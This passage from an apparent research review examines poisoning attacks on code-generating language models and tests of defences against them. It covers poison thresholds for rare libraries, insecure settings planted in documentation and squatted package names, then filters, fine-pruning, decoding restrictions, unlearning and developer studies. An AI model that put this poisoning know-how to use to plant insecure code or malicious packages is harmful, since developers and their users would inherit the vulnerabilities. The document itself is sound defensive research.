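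Scarcity probably matters more when an assistant searches for documents. In a test on Matplotlib with DeepSeek-V3, the attack began to work better once poisoned documents exceeded 3% of the documents that mentioned the library, or 0.01% of the whole collection. If the same share applied elsewhere, one poisoned page would be enough for a library with about 30 documents, while 300 would be needed for a library with 10,000. This estimate is rough because it comes from a single library, and a page that ranks first in the search results could succeed with a much smaller share. The number of competing pages matters less in a service that keeps one official page for each API.

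The type of planted content could matter too. Most of these experiments planted package names, and a model may treat an unfamiliar package as suspicious even if it has little information about the library. It has much less basis for recognizing an insecure setting in an obscure library. None of the experiments tested that case, but CloudAPIBench would be a good starting point because Jain and colleagues have already sorted its APIs by frequency. Researchers could alter each API's documentation in the same way to recommend an insecure option, then compare how often models follow the recommendation for common and rare APIs.

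## Tests of defences, from data filters to human review

Developers can search for poisoned files before training, repair the model afterwards or restrict what it writes. If these defences fail, a programmer may still notice the bad suggestion. Researchers have tested defences at each point, but mostly on popular libraries. How a defence works therefore matters as much as its test score, because it suggests whether the defence would work for a library with few clean examples.

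### Searching the training data

The most direct defence is to search the training files for insecure calls and remove those that contain them. Aghakhani and colleagues tried this with Semgrep, a tool that searches code using hand-written rules. Semgrep's public collection already had a rule for calling Jinja2 directly, and it found every poisoned file in the plain version of the Jinja2 attack. Attackers can disguise poisoned files so that such scanners miss them.

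A scanner needs rules written for each library. Jinja2 is popular and its risks are well known, but an obscure encryption library may have no rules, so a scanner would accept code that uses the library's weakest setting. A language model could perhaps check calls against each library's documentation, but none of the defence studies discussed here tested this.

Scanners for insecure code also can't catch a bait that isn't insecure. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model to recommend the company's own libraries over a rival's.

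A defender could instead look for other signs of an attack, such as an unusually large repository. The attacks by Schuster and colleagues used at least 800 files with about 180,000 lines of code, and only 1.5% of repositories in their corpus had more files or bigger ones. But repositories with more than 180,000 lines supplied 42% of the code, so a size limit would remove a lot of legitimate code. It would probably also miss an attack on a rare library, for which 100 files might be enough. That is close to the average of 94 files among the test repositories with more than ten.

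Looking for files that resemble the target's code didn't expose the poisoned files either. Schuster and colleagues ran MOSS, a tool that detects copied code, on five targeted projects. It matched an average of 42 lines between a project and the poisoned files aimed at it, and 46 lines between the project and randomly chosen files.

They expect better results from searching the corpus for a project's distinctive text, such as its module names, because few other files contain it. Dataset builders can't do this for every project, and they don't know about private ones. But the maintainers of a rare public library could run the search themselves. If only a few dozen files in an open dataset such as The Stack v3 use the library, one person could read them all, so its rarity would help the defender. Maintainers can't search the datasets that companies keep private.

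### Looking for poisoned files inside the model

Schuster and colleagues also tested two methods that use the poisoned model itself to find poisoned files. A model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called representations, and uses them to predict the next token. Poisoned files may produce different representations from clean ones.

Activation clustering reduces each file's representation to ten numbers, then sorts the files into two groups so that each file is close to the average of its own group. The defender treats one group as poisoned. The spectral signature method finds the direction in which the representations vary most and scores each file by how far it lies from the average along that direction. The defender discards the files with the highest scores.

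Both methods need some known poisoned files, to identify the poisoned group or to set the cut-off score. Schuster and colleagues gave the defender the attacker's own files, which a real defender wouldn't have. The table shows the methods' results against untargeted attacks. Its last column, calculated for this comparison, applies the rates to a library with 50 clean files and 100 poisoned ones. Without any filter, the counting model gives the bait a 67% share in that library.

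| Method | Model and bait | Clean files wrongly flagged | Poisoned files caught | Bait's share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | GPT-2, ECB | 81.0% | 86.0% | 60% |
| Activation clustering | GPT-2, SSLv3 | 45.0% | 75.0% | 48% |
| Activation clustering | Pythia, SSLv3 | 33.6% | 100.0% | 0% |
| Spectral signature | GPT-2, ECB | 83.2% | 80.0% | 70% |
| Spectral signature | GPT-2, SSLv3 | 48.8% | 43.0% | 69% |
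| Spectral signature | Pythia, SSLv3 | 20.5% | 98.0% | 5% |

On GPT-2, the spectral signature method removed a slightly larger share of clean files than of poisoned ones, so it would have increased the proportion of poisoned files in the training data. Activation clustering did better, but when the bait was ECB it would have removed four-fifths of the legitimate code. All four GPT-2 filters would still have cut the 100 poisoned files to between 14 and 57, which might be too few for the model to learn the behaviour.

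Both methods caught nearly all the SSLv3 poison in Pythia, but they also removed a fifth to a third of the clean files. The calculation assumes that the filters treat a rare library's files like any others. Code that uses an unusual library may have unusual representations, in which case the filters would remove more of the few clean examples.

### Repairing a poisoned model

Fine-pruning is based on the idea that a planted behaviour may depend on parts of the network that are mostly inactive on ordinary text. The defender removes the least active parts and then trains the model on a small set of trusted files, which also repairs some of the damage from the removal.

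Schuster and colleagues tested fine-pruning on GPT-2 by removing 80% of the units in its last layer and retraining it on clean code they had held back. After untargeted data poisoning, ECB had been the first suggestion in every test file, and fine-pruning reduced this to zero. It also removed the targeted ECB and SSLv3 suggestions. In Pythia, the targeted SSLv3 attack fell only from 96.7% to 33.3%. Fine-pruning lowered the share of ordinary completions with the right answer among the first five suggestions by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points for GPT-2 and 4.1 to 7.1 points for Pythia, which Schuster and colleagues consider a significant loss for a completion tool.

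Aghakhani and colleagues had less success with fine-pruning against the send_file attack. They removed 4% of the neurons in part of each layer and trained the model ten more times on 10,000 clean Python files. Attack@10 for the plain attack fell from 80% to 55%. Removing 8% of the neurons gave similar results.

The removal may have contributed little to this modest improvement. Training for ten passes over the poisoned data with no defence had weakened the plain attack by about the same amount, so the extra training could explain all of it.

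When the team put ten poisoned files into the 10,000 cleaning files, Attack@10 was 80% after three passes, compared with 70% for the clean set. After ten passes, it was 65%, compared with 55%. Each gap is only four of the 40 test files, so chance could explain it. The effect is still plausible, because the secure function appeared in only 88 of the roughly 246,000 files that Aghakhani and colleagues searched for it. At that rate, the cleaning set would contain about four clean examples, fewer than the ten poisoned ones.

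Fine-pruning would have even fewer relevant examples for a rare library. If a library appears in one file in a million, a cleaning set of 10,000 files has only a 1% chance of containing it. The extra training might still weaken the bait, but without examples of the library, it would not teach the model the correct call.

A developer who knows which library to protect could write secure examples for it. In the counting model, adding 1,000 secure examples to the library with 50 clean and 100 poisoned files would reduce the bait's share from 67% to 9%. Adding the same number for a call with 10,000 clean examples would make little difference. Experiments by Souly and colleagues also suggest that a small number of directly opposing examples can undo much of an attack. But a developer would have to do this for thousands of obscure libraries, and if a model wrote the examples, it might write bad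 ones for libraries it knows little about. None of these defence studies tested the idea.

### Blocking package names that don't exist

Defences against package hallucination have an advantage over defences against insecure calls, because a registry provides a complete list of valid names. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this list to control what a model can write.

PackMonitor monitors the model's answer as the model writes it, and intervenes only once the model begins an install command such as "pip install" inside a block of code. From then on, it sets the probability of every token that can't lead to a name on a list of all registered packages to zero. If the list contained only numpy, numba and pandas, a model that had written "num" could continue only with "py" or "ba", and could end the name only once it was complete.

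Liu and colleagues tested this with 706,618 names from PyPI and five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In their main test, the restriction reduced the share of recommended packages that didn't exist from between 3% and 8% to zero. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, a delay of at most 0.6 seconds. The models' scores on HumanEval didn't change, presumably because its problems rarely call for an install command.

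In a 2024 study of package hallucination, training on examples without invented package names reduced one DeepSeek model's hallucination rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but lowered its HumanEval score from 72.6% to 45.7%.

The zero rate applies only to install commands in chat answers. Liu and colleagues didn't cover dependency lists, configuration files or the work of coding agents. Their result also shows only that the packages exist. When a model is about to invent a name, the restriction can push it towards a real package unrelated to the task.

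PackMonitor handles obscure and popular packages the same way, since both are on its list, so scarcity in the training data doesn't weaken it. But the same method can't stop an insecure call to a rare library, because valid calls can be insecure. For example, a list of valid AES settings would include the insecure ECB mode.

### Training a model to stop inventing names

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, retrained the model with a method they call adaptive unlearning. The model answers coding questions and names the packages its code needs, and a program checks each name against a copy of PyPI's list. Further training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model would have written before. Without this constraint, the models became much worse at coding.

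To suppress an invented name, the method uses a loss that simplifies to

log(1 + (p / p₀)^β)

where p is the probability the model now gives the name, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β controls the strength of the effect. With β = 1, the loss is about 0.69 at the start and 0.10 once the name is ten times less likely. The training therefore pushes less and less as the name disappears. Simpler methods keep pushing, which can ruin the model's other abilities.

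Once a question stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and training continues. This stops the model from memorising the right answer to one wording. Without rewording, more than 10% of packages in the answers to test questions were still invented.

| | 7-billion-parameter model | 16-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names before | 21.2% | 27.8% |
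| Invented names after | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| Average coding score before | 67.0% | 77.4% |
| Average coding score after | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The training began with only 20 questions, chosen because they produced many invented names. The 40 test questions were rewordings of the same 20, so the results don't show whether the models would also invent fewer names on other topics. By one measure, the training also shifted the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions on general instructions about 70% as much as on package questions, though it shifted them very little on ordinary code.

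Adaptive unlearning may help least with obscure libraries, because its questions came from the 2024 study, which drew on popular subjects and widely downloaded packages. A developer would need questions about obscure libraries to find the names that models invent for them.

### Names that somebody has already registered

Checking names against a registry does not catch the dangerous names, because an attacker has registered them and they are on the registry's list. PackMonitor would allow a model to suggest such a name as soon as a developer updated the list.

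The consequences are worse for adaptive unlearning, because if an attacker registers an invented name before training begins, the check counts the name as real and training makes the model more likely to suggest it. Spracklen and colleagues point out that nothing in the process would reveal this, and recommend training with a list vetted for malicious packages. Existence checks are still useful, because people have registered only about 1% of the invented names that Churilov tracked. Blocking the rest keeps them out of code and documentation that an attacker could exploit later.

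A detector has to assess the package itself to catch registered names. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, August 2026) describes one that first checks whether a name exists on PyPI. If it does, a classifier examines ten features of the package, including the wording of its name, its listed maintainers and whether it links to GitHub. When the detector rejects a package, the model tries again, and if that fails too, a larger model takes over.

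Raj and Sahu tested this system on 300 programming requests, about a third of them written to provoke invented package names. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, answered 62% of the requests without a rejected package on its first attempt, and the whole system did so for 76%. The larger model succeeded on only 14 of the 85 requests that reached it. Both are Llama models, and they often invented the same names.

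Of the 179 packages the detector rejected, 90 were already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu describe them as low-quality lookalikes or names somebody had taken in advance, and conclude that an existence check would miss half of the problem. That is probably a large overestimate, because 54 of the 90 were names that programs use to import well-known packages, such as Pillow and scikit-image. The detector reads import lines as well as install commands, so many of these rejections were probably false alarms about correct code. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that they didn't check all of the packages.

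The classifier also added little, since a simple rule that used only the number of maintainers and the GitHub link did just as well. Both scored high, but this is weak evidence that they would detect attacks, because a package that doesn't exist has no maintainers or links. An attacker can easily add a convincing link, and Raj and Sahu didn't test this.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) gives each warning a probability of being a real problem, so that a team can decide which warnings should block a program and which should only prompt a closer look. If a package is less than 180 days old and its author field is empty, the probability starts at 30%, as if three out of ten earlier cases had been bad. Each case that a reviewer confirms as harmless lowers it, so 20 harmless cases in a row would bring it to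 3 in 30, or 10%. The starting value is the team's judgement, and no data support it yet.

They tested the detector on 1,734 programs by six models. Two-thirds came from a standard set of realistic tasks. After allowing for import names that differ from install names, they found that none of these programs imported a nonexistent package. This is a much better result than in Churilov's study, perhaps because the realistic tasks mostly specify which library to use.

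The other 600 programs came from requests that named niche or invented libraries, and 244 of them imported something that didn't exist. This suggests that a user who asks for a library that doesn't exist will often get code for it. It doesn't show that the models invent names for obscure topics unprompted, because they were largely doing what the requests asked.

The check for new packages with little information added ten warnings, all caused by two packages. Hillah and colleagues say that both may be legitimate young projects. Neither team tested its detector on packages known to be malicious, so these studies don't show how many real attacks such checks would catch. Researchers could measure this by running the detectors on copies of packages that registries have removed as malware.

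Rare libraries are a particular problem for this kind of detector because a small legitimate project may look like an attacker's new package, with one maintainer, few releases and an almost empty description. Raj and Sahu expect their detector to misjudge new legitimate packages for months. Users of obscure libraries would therefore see more false alarms than other programmers and might learn to ignore them.

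#### Refusing to register risky names

Registries can block package names that models often invent, so that no attacker can register them. PyPI and npm already block some names. A blocked name is harmless in any model's answers, even on topics where the model has seen few examples.

A registry can block invented names only if it knows them. A short list could cover a large share of the invented mentions, because the names that all five of Churilov's models invented made up 42% of them. Blocking the remaining names would take a much longer list, since most came up only once or twice, and each new model may invent others. Blocking that many names would also stop honest developers from using sensible ones. Names invented for obscure libraries would probably be the last to reach such a list, because few people ask for them.

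### Whether programmers notice

If other defences fail, the programmer decides whether to use an insecure suggestion. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied this decision with an online survey and a laboratory experiment.

About 90% of the 238 people in the survey were students, though most had done paid programming work. Almost all respondents (95%) had used AI coding tools. About half "often" or "always" trusted tools that complete code as they type, but 12% said the same about tools that write code from a description. Only three people mentioned security as a reason for trusting or distrusting the tools, and 92% of those who answered a follow-up question had not heard of poisoning attacks. When respondents looked at code that used AES, 18.5% found the insecure line.

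For the experiment, Oh and colleagues recruited 30 professional developers with an average of ten years' experience, 12 of whom worked in security. Ten had a code completion tool, ten had a tool that wrote code from descriptions, and ten had no AI tool. Both tools used a CodeGen model with 6.1 billion parameters, which the team had poisoned. The developers didn't know about the poisoning or that the study was about security.

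Every developer had to encrypt social security numbers with AES, look up students in a database, and find a website's internet address by running a system command. The table shows how many developers wrote vulnerable code, with the share who had accepted the planted suggestion in parentheses. The encryption figures for the group without a tool leave out one developer who didn't finish that task.

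| Vulnerability | Completion tool | Tool that writes from descriptions | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the code | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) | 44% |
| ECB mode | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) | 20% |

Developers who could ask for whole pieces of code accepted the planted flaws most often, even though survey respondents had said they trusted such tools less. These developers typically skimmed the code, checked that it worked and submitted it. Many in the completion group began by searching the web and copied code from there, so the tool had fewer chances to make a suggestion. One of them had already chosen the secure CBC mode but accepted ECB while trying to fix an unrelated error.

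Poisoning made little difference to the database task, because nine of the ten developers without a tool also wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection. The attack had the clearest effect on the encryption mode, which most developers chose safely on their own.

Security experience didn't protect people from the ECB suggestion. Seven of the 12 security specialists used ECB, compared with five of the 17 other developers who finished the task. Of the four specialists who had the completion tool, three used ECB. The groups are too small to show that specialists do worse, but these results give no reason to rely on expertise alone.

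The experiment had no group with an unpoisoned AI tool, so its results don't separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of using an AI tool. The figures in parentheses in the table are more informative because they include only flaws that came from the planted suggestions. The groups were also small, and the tools are now old. Developers who hand whole tasks to an agent may read even less of the code, although a newer model might also point out the flaw.

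#### Unfamiliar libraries

Oh and colleagues didn't test whether programmers do worse with unfamiliar libraries, and neither did the other defence studies discussed here. All three tasks used well-known tools, and the AES task named PyCryptodome, a popular encryption library for Python. The developers who searched the web could easily find safe examples. An obscure library might have no tutorial to copy, and its manual might mention a bad setting only deep in the text, if at all.

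The survey is slight evidence that people rely on AI most when they know least. Among respondents who used tools that write code from descriptions, the most common main use (20%) was producing standard code or an outline, particularly in programming languages they didn't know well. But someone who has never used a library may read its manual more carefully than someone who has set up AES many times.

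Researchers could test this by giving developers the same encryption task with either a popular library or a copy of it that has an invented name, different function names and its own manual. Both versions would have the same insecure option, and the tool would suggest it equally often. If developers using the unfamiliar copy accepted the suggestion more often, a rare library would be an easier target even if poisoning its code were no easier. The experiment should also include people reviewing code they didn't write, because Oh and colleagues tested only programmers writing their own.
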